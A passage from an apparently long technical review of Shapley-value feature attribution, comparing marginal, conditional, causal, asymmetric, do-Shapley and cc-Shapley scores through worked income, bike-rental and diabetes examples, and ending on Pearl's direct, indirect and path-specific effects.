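Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop this line of work. Their main example has two features, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and X₂ is always an exact copy of X₁. The model is f = x₁, so it never looks at X₂. The conditional expectation of the output is:

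- 1/2 if we know neither feature
- x₁ if we know X₁
- x₂, which equals x₁, if we know X₂
- x₁ if we know both

When X₂ joins first, it changes the expected output by x₁ − 1/2, and when it joins second, it changes nothing. Its score is the average, x₁/2 − 1/4, so when x₁ = 1, X₁ and the unused X₂ each score 1/4. With marginal expectations, knowing X₂ leaves the expected output at 1/2, so X₂ contributes nothing in either order and scores 0, while X₁ scores the full x₁ − 1/2.

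This is consistent with the guarantee that a feature with no contribution gets a Shapley value of zero, because the guarantee concerns v, the function that gives the expected prediction for each set of known features. In the conditional version, learning X₂ reveals X₁ and so changes the value of v, although changing X₂ would not change f.

Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out in 2019 that conditional scores can credit unused features. Janzing and colleagues add a causal reason to prefer the marginal version. Since an engineer can set each model input separately, intervening on some of them gives exactly the marginal expectation. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was the right quantity, and only their justification for it was wrong. Janzing and colleagues note that the SHAP code for tree models has since changed to use the marginal version.

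They also compared the two versions on linear models, where they took a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average as the correct attribution. One test used simulated normal data with three or ten features, some of which had a coefficient of zero. Another used 10,299 records of smartphone measurements. Each of its 1,000 runs picked four of the 561 features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained the prediction for a random record. In histograms of the errors, the marginal scores did better, and in the simulated data they were most precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

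That result was close to guaranteed, because a linear model's marginal score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Any error in the marginal version comes from sampling. Aas and colleagues' simulations favour the conditional version for the same reason, so neither experiment helps us choose between the definitions.

The names have also caused confusion. Because of the argument about interventions, many papers call marginal Shapley values "interventional" and conditional ones "observational". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them as controversial, and it lists Aas and colleagues as supporters of the interventional version, although they argued against it. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional version, reports that "marginal" and "conditional" are now common names, and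 that the marginal version remains widely used because it is simpler to compute and has easy-to-use software.

### Two applicants with the same prediction

Heskes and colleagues agree that a Shapley value should rest on interventions, but they reject separating the model's inputs from the real-world features. If we separate them, setting one input leaves the others unchanged by definition, so marginal scores can represent only direct effects. A root cause that works through other features, such as a genetic marker, then gets no credit. Heskes and colleagues argue that this is far from how people assign causes.

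Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature, which depends on the season. Take two days at 13 degrees Celsius, one in autumn and one in winter. The marginal explanation is the same for both, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. They appeal to norm theory in psychology, which holds that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal in the circumstances.

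The income model shows the same thing. It predicts 3 both for the applicant above and for one who has the same education and job role but comes from a poor family (S = −1).

| Applicant and version | Status | Education | Job role |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1, marginal | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S = 1, conditional | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| S = −1, marginal | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S = −1, conditional | −0.80 | 1.45 | 2.35 |

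The conditional scores give the second applicant more credit for her education and job, which are further above what one would expect from her background. A supporter of marginal scores can answer that the program treats the two applicants identically, so an explanation of the program should too. I find this convincing for explaining the program, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand the applicants.

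Conditional scores don't really help that person either. Heskes and colleagues show that the scores are the same for four causal structures with the same joint distribution. In the income example, status scores 0.69 whether it causes education, education causes it, or hidden common causes produce all the correlations. Conditional scores reflect real-world relations only as correlations. Telling these cases apart requires a causal graph, which Heskes and colleagues' own method uses.

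### Inputs that no person could have

A different objection is that computing marginal expectations means running the model on cases that cannot occur. In the copied-feature example, fixing X₂ at 1 and drawing X₁ from its usual distribution gives X₁ = 0 half the time, although the two features are always equal in the data. The problem is milder in the income example. Only about 1 in 740 people with E = 1 has a job role of −1 or lower, but when we set E to 1 and draw job roles from everybody, about 1 case in 6 does.

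For f = E + 2R this is harmless, because the same formula holds everywhere. But data constrain a learned model only on the inputs they cover. In the copied-feature example, the models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = 101x₁ − 100x₂ give identical outputs in every case that can occur, so a training algorithm has no basis in the data for choosing between them. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, the marginal scores of X₁ and X₂ are 0.5 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 0.5 in the second, and 50.5 and −50 in the third. Both conditional scores are 0.25 in all three models.

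In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied how much this matters in practice for permutation importance and partial dependence plots. Permutation importance shuffles one feature among the cases and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Partial dependence plots overwrite one feature with the same value in every case and average the predictions. Hooker and Mentch point out that if we shuffle pregnancy status in a model that also includes sex, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men.

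They simulated an outcome that depends linearly on ten features. The first five had a coefficient of 1, the ninth had 1.2, and all were independent except the first two, whose correlation they varied. With no correlation, linear models, random forests and neural networks all ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9 and 2,000 cases, permutation importance in forests and networks ranked the first two above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the ninth. The linear models still gave the right ranking, so the problem requires a flexible model as well as shuffling and correlation.

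Hooker and Mentch showed why in a smaller simulation. They trained random forests on an outcome that depended only on x₁, with an irrelevant feature, x₂, correlated with it at 0.9. Almost no training cases had a high value of one feature and a low value of the other. Each tree in a forest predicts by averaging nearby training cases, and for such a mixed case the nearest ones may be low on both features or high on both, so the prediction depends on x₂. Shuffling x₂ creates many mixed cases, which makes the irrelevant feature look important.

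*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats the ten-feature test and again finds that ordinary shuffling gives the two correlated features scores that differ from their true values. Restricting the shuffling to plausible combinations lowers the scores. Hooker and Mentch recommend either such restrictions or removing the feature and retraining the model.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that the objection also applies to Shapley values, since marginal expectations mix features in the same way. I think the objection is weaker against Janzing and colleagues than it first appears. The forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so shuffling described the forest correctly but misdescribed the process that produced the data. Molnar and colleagues accept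 that extrapolation can be the right choice for somebody who wants to know how a model behaves outside its data. An auditor looking for strange behaviour might want to know this, but a bank customer probably does not, because her attributions could then depend mostly on predictions for people who do not exist.

### Loans and genes

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They recommend marginal scores for explaining a particular model and conditional scores for learning about the process behind the data.

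Their case for marginal scores uses records from LendingClub, a lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. Following each ranking, they set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time, and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of default. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

No order can do better than the one given by the marginal scores, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. A feature's marginal score is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when we set that feature to its average. The experiment also changes each input on its own. If an applicant gets a better job, several other entries on the form may change too, and the experiment can't show what would happen then.

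To test conditional scores, they used gene activity measured in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that gives many features a coefficient of zero. A lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores.

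This is a better argument, since Chen and colleagues knew which genes mattered and did not define them by either kind of score. But in their simulation, genes influenced the drug response and never the reverse. If the response changed the activity of other genes, those genes would also receive credit under conditional scores. Marginal scores recovered a similar number of genes when the model was an elastic net, a regression that shares coefficients among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

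Chen and colleagues think conditional scores could also help detect bias. They trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a conditional score because it is correlated with the inputs. A model could depend in the same way on a sensitive feature that its designers deliberately left out. In the income example, we could detect the link with family status from the conditional score of 0.69, but not from the marginal score of 0. Chen and colleagues admit that a simple correlation analysis could also detect such links.

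Adding body mass index to the explanation lowered the scores of the other features, although the model had not changed. This can change how features rank. If we explain the income prediction of 3 using only education and job role, the conditional scores are 1.4 for education and 1.6 for job role, so job role ranks first. Adding the unused status column changes these scores to 1.16 and 1.14, so education ranks first. Anyone who reports conditional scores should therefore say which columns the calculation included.

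### When changing an input tells us about the world

Marginal scores describe a program, but people often read them as facts about the world. Sometimes this is justified, and partial dependence is the easiest place to see when. The partial dependence of a model on feature j at the value x is

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(case i with feature j set to x)

where N is the number of cases. This is the marginal expectation with one known feature. It is also the back-door adjustment formula with all the other features as the adjustment set, provided f gives the true average outcome for each combination of features. Janzing and colleagues mention Zhao and Hastie's *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019) among the earlier sources for these ideas. Molnar and colleagues state the conditions: partial dependence equals the average causal effect on the real outcome if the model predicts well and the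 remaining features are a valid adjustment set.

Suppose real incomes follow E + 2R plus independent noise, so the income model is as good as a model can be. For job role, the remaining features are status and education. They block every back-door path and neither is a descendant of job role, so setting R to 1 raises the partial dependence by 2, which is the true effect on income. For education, the remaining features include job role, which education affects, so partial dependence rises by 1 when the true effect is 2.2. For status, partial dependence does not rise at all, although the true effect is 1.9. The same model and formula give the correct causal effect for only one of the three features, and the output does not show which one.

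A model can also use features that the outcome causes. Suppose we add a person's home value, H, to the inputs, and H equals income plus noise. If this noise and the noise in income both have a variance of 1, the best prediction of income is 0.5E + R + 0.5H. Adding 1 to H raises the prediction by 0.5, but giving someone a more expensive house would not raise their income. The coefficients of education and job role have also halved, although both features affect income as much as before.

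Molnar and colleagues give an example of this kind with five features. They simulated data from a structural causal model in which every relation is linear with a coefficient of 1, and fitted a linear regression:

ŷ = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅

The model explains 94.3% of the variance, and all five coefficients are of similar size, but x₃, x₄ and x₅ do not cause the outcome. High accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a causal reading.

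Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, try to work out what would be enough. They take a feature with values 0 and 1, change it from 0 to 1 in every case while keeping the other inputs fixed, and average the change in the prediction. Their first theorem is that this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, under four conditions:

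- The data contain no conditional independences beyond those the causal graph implies.
- The model reproduces the probability of the outcome for each combination of features.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- No feature is a consequence of the outcome.

This approach is attractive because it does not require knowing how the features affect one another. A biologist may be confident that gene activity affects the production of a protein without knowing how the genes are connected. The theorem is a little too strong as stated, because positive and negative changes can cancel in the average even for a direct cause, and the conditions do not exclude every such case. It also covers only direct causes. For the income model, such a test would identify education and job role but not status, which agrees with Heskes and colleagues' point that marginal scores show only direct effects.

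Unobserved causes lead to false positives. For example, a model might predict salary from a school test score and private tutoring. Ability is unobserved and affects both salary and the score, tutoring raises only the score, and the score has no effect on salary. Among pupils with the same score, those who had tutoring will on average have less ability, so an accurate model will predict lower salaries for them, which makes tutoring look like a direct cause of low pay.

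Cheng and colleagues can catch this error because tutoring on its own is independent of salary, which a statistical test will show. The test score also gets a non-zero effect, which they accept because the score stands in for ability. Other false positives survive the test, but Cheng and colleagues report that these were rare in their experiments. They do not recommend a causal reading at all if an unobserved direct cause has neither a cause nor an effect among the recorded features, a situation that can rarely be ruled out in real data.

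### Which question each score answers

Marginal scores measure how much a program's output depends on each number we give it. For that purpose, Janzing and colleagues are right, and Lundberg and Lee's approximation needs no correction. The score for status is 0 regardless of how families, schools and employers are connected.

Conditional scores measure how much learning a feature improves our guess at the program's output. Status does improve the guess, so a score of 0.69 is correct by that measure, and Aas and colleagues' methods are a good way to estimate it. But the score does not measure a causal effect, because it would be the same if all the arrows between the features were reversed or missing.

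An applicant who asks whether her family background held her back wants to know what the model would have predicted if her background had been different and her education and career had changed with it. Neither score measures this, because neither uses a graph of how the features cause one another.

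## Shapley values computed from a causal graph

To let a change in family background carry through to education and career, Heskes and colleagues redefine v, the expected prediction for each set of known features. Their version sets those features instead of observing them:

v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)]

Here x_T is the person's actual values of the features in T. All other features come from the distribution that the intervention produces, so only features downstream of those in T respond to the intervention. The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same, and the scores still sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Heskes and colleagues call these scores causal Shapley values because "interventional" already referred to the marginal version.

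### The income example with its arrows

The model f = E + 2R predicts 3 for an applicant with S = E = R = 1. With the original arrows (S → E, S → R and E → R), v takes these values:

| Features set to 1 | Averages of the other features | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | S = 0, E = 0, R = 0 | 0 |
| S | E = 0.5, R = 0.7 | 1.9 |
| E | S = 0, R = 0.6 | 2.2 |
| R | S = 0, E = 0 | 2.0 |
| S and E | R = 1 | 3.0 |
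| S and R | E = 0.5 | 2.5 |
| E and R | S = 0 | 3.0 |
| All three | | 3.0 |

Status raises the expected prediction by 1.9 when it joins first, by 0.8 right after education, by 0.5 right after job role, and by nothing when it joins last. Its score is therefore

(1/3)(1.9) + (1/6)(0.8) + (1/6)(0.5) + (1/3)(0) = 0.85

The same calculation gives 1.25 for education and 0.90 for job role. For background, education and job role, the marginal scores were 0, 1 and 2, and the conditional scores were 0.69, 1.16 and 1.14. Job role scores lower here than under either earlier method. Marginal scores give it credit that the causal scores assign to its causes. Conditional scores also give it credit for being evidence of a good education and a privileged background, though setting someone's job role changes neither.

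For the applicant from a poor family (S = −1, with the same education and role), the causal scores are −0.85, 1.95 and 1.90, so her background did count against her. Setting status to −1 lowers the average prediction by 1.9, more than twice the size of her status score. The score is smaller because in four of the six orders, education or job role is already fixed when status is added and can no longer change with it. A causal Shapley value is a share of the prediction, and it doesn't measure how much higher the prediction would have been with a different background.

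Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution in two. The direct part is the change in the expected prediction when a feature takes its actual value and the other features keep the distribution they had. The indirect part is the further change when the distribution of the other features shifts as a result. For the first applicant, all of status's 0.85 is indirect and all of job role's 0.90 is direct, while education's contribution is 0.75 direct and 0.50 indirect.

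### Four graphs that fit the same data

Heskes and colleagues compare the versions on a problem with two features and a model, f = βX₂, that ignores X₁. Both features have mean zero, and among cases with X₁ = x₁ the average of X₂ is αx₁. Four different causal structures can produce this:

- In a chain, X₁ causes X₂. Season affects temperature, for example, and the model predicts bike rentals from temperature.
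- In a fork, X₂ causes X₁. Here X₂ could be season and X₁ temperature, with a model that predicts hotel occupancy from season.
- With a confounder, a hidden common cause links the features. Obesity and sleep apnoea might share a genetic predisposition, and the model predicts hours of sleep.
- In a cycle, the features influence each other, which is the more common view of obesity and sleep apnoea.

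The two scores always sum to βx₂, and only three patterns of credit occur:

| Pattern | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | βx₂ |
| Even split | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ |
| Root cause | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ |

The next table shows which pattern each version produces. The asymmetric versions count only the orders in which a cause joins before its effect.

| Graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
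|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Direct only | Even split | Even split | Root cause | Root cause |
| Fork | Direct only | Even split | Direct only | Direct only | Direct only |
| Confounder | Direct only | Even split | Direct only | Even split | Direct only |
| Cycle | Direct only | Even split | Even split | Even split | Even split |

In the chain, if X₁ joins first, setting it changes the average of X₂ to αx₁ and the expected prediction to αβx₁. If X₁ joins second, X₂ is already fixed at its actual value, so setting X₁ does not change the expected prediction. The causal score averages the two orders, which gives the factor of one half. In the fork, setting X₁ does not change X₂, because heating the air does not change the season, so X₁ scores zero in both orders.

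Marginal scores agree with the causal ones in two rows and conditional scores in the other two.

The cycle needs a stronger assumption than the table suggests. The first section's graphs allow no cycles, so Heskes and colleagues use an extension of do-calculus and treat setting one feature as equivalent to observing it. This holds if the features settle into an equilibrium in which each keeps adjusting to its usual distribution given the other, but it doesn't hold for feedback in general. For example, suppose X₁ = 0.5X₂ + noise and X₂ = 0.5X₁ + noise, with equal noise variances. X₂ then averages 0.8 among cases where X₁ = 1, but 0.5 when X₁ is set to 1.

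### Knowing only part of the order

Few analysts could draw a complete causal graph for real data. Heskes and colleagues require only a causal chain graph. To build one, an analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and specifies whether the correlations within each group come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence.

The method computes v(T) by going through the groups in order and drawing each group's features outside T given the features in earlier groups. The draw also depends on the group's own members in T if the group's features influence each other, but not if they share hidden common causes, because setting one feature breaks its link to the others. Every step uses an ordinary conditional distribution, so existing software for conditional scores needs only a small change and takes no longer to run.

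Both sides of the earlier dispute over model inputs turn up as special cases. If all features form one group with hidden common causes, the causal scores equal the marginal ones, and if they form one group with mutual influence, they equal the conditional ones. The scores for the applicant with S = E = R = 1 show how much depends on the grouping:

| Assumption about the features | Status | Education | Job role |
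|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common causes only (marginal) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mutual influence among all three (conditional) | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Status first; education and role share hidden causes | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| Status first; education and role influence each other | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Original arrows | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| Original arrows, but education causes status | 0.33 | 1.73 | 0.93 |

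Every row uses the same data, model and applicant. An analyst who correctly puts status first but leaves education and job role in one group will rank job role above education, however she explains their correlation. The full graph ranks education above job role. A partial order is easier to defend than a full graph, but its scores can rank features wrongly, not just less precisely.

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained boosted decision trees on seven features: the number of days since January 2011, two numbers that encode the time of year, and four weather measurements. They put the features in the causal order trend, season, weather, and assumed hidden common causes within the season group and mutual influence within the weather group. Marginal scores attributed the predictions mostly to temperature, while causal scores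 gave the season much more credit for busy summers and quiet winters.

Two days in these data, 10 October and 3 December 2012, correspond to the paper's earlier example of two days at 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first and 6,241 for the second. The marginal scores barely differed between the two days, and the asymmetric scores depended almost entirely on season. The causal scores credited both temperature and season, and they differed between the days.

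This comparison shows that the versions differ on real data, but it doesn't show that people prefer the causal explanation. Heskes and colleagues call the causal explanation sensible but say user studies should still check this. They also assumed that the features are jointly normal, which describes the two season variables poorly because they trace a circle over the year.

### Letting causes go first

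Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed a different way of using causal knowledge in 2019. Their asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional expectation but average only over orders in which known causes join before their effects. In the income example, the only such order is status, education, job role. For S = E = R = 1, status gets 1.9, education gets 3 − 1.9 = 1.1, and job role gets 3 − 3 = 0. The interventional v gives the same numbers because, by rule 2 of do-calculus, setting the known features is equivalent to observing them when there are no hidden common causes and the known features always come before the unknown ones.

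Job role scores zero, even though its coefficient is the largest in the model, because this applicant has exactly the role that her background and education predict (0.4 + 0.6 = 1). In this linear example, the asymmetric scores are 1.9 times status, 2.2 times the noise in education and 2 times the noise in job role. For the applicant from a poor family, they are −1.9, 3.3 and 1.6, so she gets credit for having done far better than her background predicted. The variances of these three terms gave the intrinsic scores in the section on average causal effects, a kind of score that Janzing and colleagues introduced and Saha and colleagues later used for neural networks.

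Restricting the orders cannot replace the do-operator. When two features share a hidden confounder, neither comes first, so both orders count, and the asymmetric conditional version still credits a feature that has no effect on the prediction. Heskes and colleagues therefore treat the choice of orders and the choice of v as separate decisions. They see a case for the asymmetric causal version when events follow a clear order in time, because according to some psychological theories people then blame the root cause. According to other theories, people imagine several scenarios, which is closer to averaging over all orders.

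The asymmetric versions do not guarantee that two features with the same influence on v get the same score, and this makes them unstable. For example, a model might output 1 if two independent coin flips differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one flip leaves the expected output at 1/2, and knowing both determines the output. When the output is 1, each flip scores 1/4. If the graph gains an arrow of zero strength from the first flip to the second, the flips remain independent, but the first must now join first, so it scores 0 and the second scores 1/2. The causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

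Heskes and colleagues repeated this with neural networks. For each causal strength, they trained 100 networks on 100 cases each. As the causal influence got weaker, the gap between the causal scores shrank to zero, but the gap between the asymmetric scores did not. An additive model such as E + 2R does not have this problem, because with independent features each one adds the same amount in every order. For other models, an analyst who is unsure whether a weak influence exists can move half of the credit by drawing the arrow.

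### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

A video streaming company may care less about why a model predicts that a customer will leave than about why customers leave. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, use this example to introduce do-Shapley values, which replace the model's prediction with the real outcome Y:

v(T) = E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)]

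The analyst can't feed arbitrary inputs into the process that makes customers leave, so they have to infer v from past data and a graph. If Y is a model's output, the formula reduces to the causal Shapley value.

The two versions often agree. If real incomes follow E + 2R plus independent noise, the do-Shapley values for income are again 0.85, 1.25 and 0.90. The two versions differ when a model uses a consequence of the outcome. In the previous section's example, home value H equals income plus noise, and the best prediction of income is 0.5E + R + 0.5H. For an applicant with S = E = R = 1 and H = 3, home value has a causal Shapley value of about 0.52 because changing it changes the prediction, but its do-Shapley value for income is 0 because it has no effect on income.

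Jung and colleagues support their definition with four requirements that only do-Shapley values meet. The scores must sum to the expected outcome when somebody sets all the features to their actual values (taking the average outcome as zero). A feature that never affects the outcome must score zero. Two features with the same effects must score the same. The sum of the scores for any group of features must closely approximate the effect of setting that group. Because the requirements themselves refer to interventions, this argument will not persuade anyone who wants to measure something else.

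### Whether the data determine the scores

With n features, v has 2ⁿ values, and hidden common causes can make some of them impossible to compute from observed data. If nobody has recorded status, the effect of education is one of these, so the data can't determine education's do-Shapley value.

Jung and colleagues give a sufficient condition that a computer can check quickly. It requires that no chain of hidden common causes links a feature to one of its direct effects. The income example fails this condition without a status column, because status is then a hidden common cause of education and job role, and education also affects job role directly. The condition always holds if there are no hidden common causes.

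*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) proves that the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable. An analyst with 20 features therefore has to check 20 effects instead of about a million. She can do this before training anything, whereas earlier methods might run for hours before reaching a set of features whose effect the data could not determine. If any of the 20 effects is not identifiable, she needs further assumptions, for example about the form of the equations.

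### One learned model for every intervention

Identifiable effects still take work to estimate, and Jung and colleagues developed three estimators for them. The first weights each case by the inverse of the probability of its feature values, and the second fits regressions for the outcome. The third combines the two, and its estimate converges to the true value if either the probabilities or the regressions are correct. They tested these on simulated data with three features, where the outcome was 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ plus noise, and compared the resulting rankings of features with the ranking by true do-Shapley values. On three different graphs, the combined estimator had rank correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true ranking, while conditional Shapley values had −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. The low correlations show that conditional Shapley values can differ greatly from do-Shapley values,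 even nearly reversing the ranking.

On a more complicated graph, each set of features may need its own formula, with its own fitted models. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) avoids these formulas by training a single structural causal model, with the given graph and flexible equations, to reproduce the observed data. It then computes v(T) by setting the features in T inside the learned model, simulating many cases and averaging the outcome.

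If an effect is identifiable, any model with the right graph that fits the data perfectly must give the right answer, even if its learned equations differ from the real ones. No real model fits perfectly, so Parafita and colleagues tested how much this matters on simulated data, in 30 repetitions of 1,000 cases each. Models that fitted the data better gave more accurate scores. A linear model did poorly, while flexible neural models came close to the true scores. Unlike Jung and colleagues' combined estimator, this approach has no protection against errors in one part of the model. It is also sensitive to mistakes in the graph.

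Feature scores may not sum to the real outcome. For the applicant with S = E = R = 1, the scores sum to 3, but she might earn 3.4. Parafita and colleagues also prove that the remaining 0.4 can be assigned to the noise in income as a separate score, without changing the other scores, provided that the noise is simply added to the features' effect and that income shares no hidden causes with the features.

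### Skipping interventions that make no difference

Once education and job role are both set, setting status has no effect on the prediction, because every route from status to the prediction runs through one of them. So v is the same for {E, R} and {S, E, R}, and one simulation gives both values. Parafita and colleagues reduce every set this way, dropping any feature whose routes to the outcome are all blocked by other features in the set, and store the result for reuse.

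How much computation the method saves depends on the graph. In the chain S → E → R → Y, only the feature nearest the outcome matters in any set, so four simulations cover all eight sets. In random graphs with up to 20 features, where each possible arrow had a probability of 0.1, the share of sets skipped rose to about 90% as the graphs grew. On denser graphs, with a probability of 0.25, the method was about ten times as fast as simulating every set and twice as fast as storing results without reducing the sets. The gain was smaller in a test with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, where the time fell from 26 minutes to 21, because sampled sets rarely coincide when there are so many features.

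Witter and colleagues turn the same idea into an exact method. They group feature sets into classes by which features are blocked, and rewrite each Shapley value as a weighted sum over the classes. Their algorithm finds the classes without listing all the sets. It starts from the set of all features, removes one unblocked feature at a time, and repeats this for every set it reaches. The running time is proportional to the number of classes, which ranges from roughly n, the number of features, to 2ⁿ.

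If there are too many classes to visit them all, the algorithm visits as many different classes as the budget allows and estimates the scores from those. Witter and colleagues tested it on causal models learned from real data sets. With a budget close to the number of classes, its errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the best general-purpose estimators. Once the budget covered all the classes, its scores were exact, while the general-purpose estimators were still inexact with twice that budget. Across 156 data sets, the number of classes was often well below 2ⁿ. The learned models were assumed to be correct in these tests, so the results measure the accuracy of the calculation, not of the graphs.

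These shortcuts save little computation when a model uses every feature as an input. Each feature then has its own arrow to the prediction, which no other feature can block, so all 2ⁿ sets remain distinct. The income model needs seven simulations instead of eight only because status is not an input. The shortcuts help most with do-Shapley values for real outcomes, which usually have fewer direct causes.

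### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

So far the features have mostly been causes of what the model predicts. Diagnosis runs the other way, since a doctor infers a disease from its effects. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that Shapley values go wrong in such cases, and they illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

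G is blood glucose, C is the carbohydrate content of the breakfast, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. In the simulated population, 15% have diabetes, C has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise has standard deviation 10. C and Y are independent, but both affect G, so G is a collider.

Suppose the test shows 130. If C was 20, breakfast explains little of the reading, and the probability of diabetes is about 99%. The probability is 21% if C was 60 and below 0.1% if C was 100. An accurate model must therefore lower its prediction as C rises if the glucose value stays the same. Statisticians call C a suppressor because it carries no information about diabetes on its own but removes irrelevant variation from a feature that does.

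Conditional Shapley values turn this correction into a negative score for a large breakfast, which a reader could easily take as evidence that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Causal Shapley values have the same problem. Setting C alone leaves the average prediction at 15%, because a larger breakfast also raises glucose and the model corrects for it. The negative score comes entirely from the order in which glucose joins first. C then rises while glucose stays fixed, which the model treats as evidence against diabetes. For a patient with C = 100 and G = 130, the versions give these scores:

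| Version | Carbohydrates | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Causal | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.06 |

The causal score for carbohydrates is twice as far from zero as the conditional one. It is defensible as a description of the model, which does use carbohydrates in this way, and misleads only a reader who wants to learn about diabetes. The do-Shapley values avoid this error, but they are zero for both carbohydrates and glucose, because neither feature causes diabetes. These values are correct but useless to a doctor who wants to know what the blood test contributed.

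Martin and Haufe's own proposal, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, treats the feature under study differently from the rest. It observes that feature and sets the others, which they call the context:

φ(Xⱼ) = Σ_T w(T) × { E[Y | Xⱼ, do(T)] − E[Y | do(T)] }

Here T runs over the sets of other features, and w(T) is the usual Shapley weight. Setting glucose removes the arrows into it, so glucose no longer links breakfast to diabetes, and carbohydrates score zero in every context. Observing glucose still gives information about diabetes, so its own score is nonzero. For this patient the score is negative, because 130 is close to what a healthy person would show after such a breakfast. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature d-separated from the outcome gets a cc-Shapley value of zero.

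Scoring each feature on its own would also remove collider bias, but it would miss features that matter only in combination. The earlier model that compares two coin flips shows this, because one flip alone reveals nothing about the model's output. Martin and Haufe instead use the product of two independent coin flips (each 0 or 1) and mistakenly say that neither flip is informative alone. Knowing that one flip is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

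Because of this unequal treatment, the scores no longer sum to the prediction minus the average. In the last row of the table, they sum to −0.06, while the predicted probability is 0.15 below average. The scores are also not causal effects. For the income example with S = E = R = 1, the cc-Shapley values are 0.85, 1.38 and 1.21, a total of 3.44 for a prediction of 3. Education and job role score higher than under the causal version because observing them still gives information about their causes. The method removes the bias from colliders but keeps some of the association due to confounders. Martin and Haufe accept this because a feature could not otherwise get credit for being an effect of the outcome.

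The largest experiment used 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features to measure how one feature's coefficient changed when a second feature was added. If the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often moved the coefficient far from its original value, while setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. This held even with graphs learned from the data, but the simulations had linear equations and non-normal noise, the conditions under which the graph-learning algorithm works.

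A second simulation used body mass index and two measures of blood sugar as features. Conditional Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, although it was a risk factor in the simulation. The cc-Shapley values had the correct sign. The one real data set recorded protein concentrations in cells and had a published causal graph. Martin and Haufe predicted one protein, PKA, from seven others. For two of them, PKC and P38, the conditional Shapley values departed from the simple association with PKA, while the cc-Shapley values stayed closer to it. This agreement is weak evidence because the right answer is unknown and simple associations can themselves come from confounding.

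The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a context. Martin and Haufe did not test faster approximations. They assume a known graph with no hidden common causes, which they admit is usually an oversimplification. Each feature must also mean the same thing in every case, so the method does not apply directly to images, where the same pixel may show a face in one picture and the sky in another.

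## Effects that reach the output by more than one path

A causal Shapley value gives each feature a single share of the prediction, whatever path its influence takes. An applicant whose family background counted against her may also want to know how. It could have limited her education, left her without the contacts that lead to senior jobs, or kept her out of those jobs by limiting her education.

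### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Pearl gave the standard definitions in 2001. Suppose a feature X moves from a baseline x* to a new value x. Let M stand for the mediators between X and the output, and let M(x) be the values they would take in a given case if somebody set X to x. If f(x, m) is the prediction when X = x and M = m, then

Total effect = E[f(x, M(x))] − E[f(x*, M(x*))]

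Direct effect = E[f(x, M(x*))] − E[f(x*, M(x*))]

Indirect effect = E[f(x*, M(x))] − E[f(x*, M(x*))]

The direct effect is the change in output when the feature changes but the mediators keep their baseline values. The indirect effect is the change in output when the feature keeps its baseline value but the mediators take the values they would have had if it had changed. A model can evaluate both combinations, even though no person could experience either.

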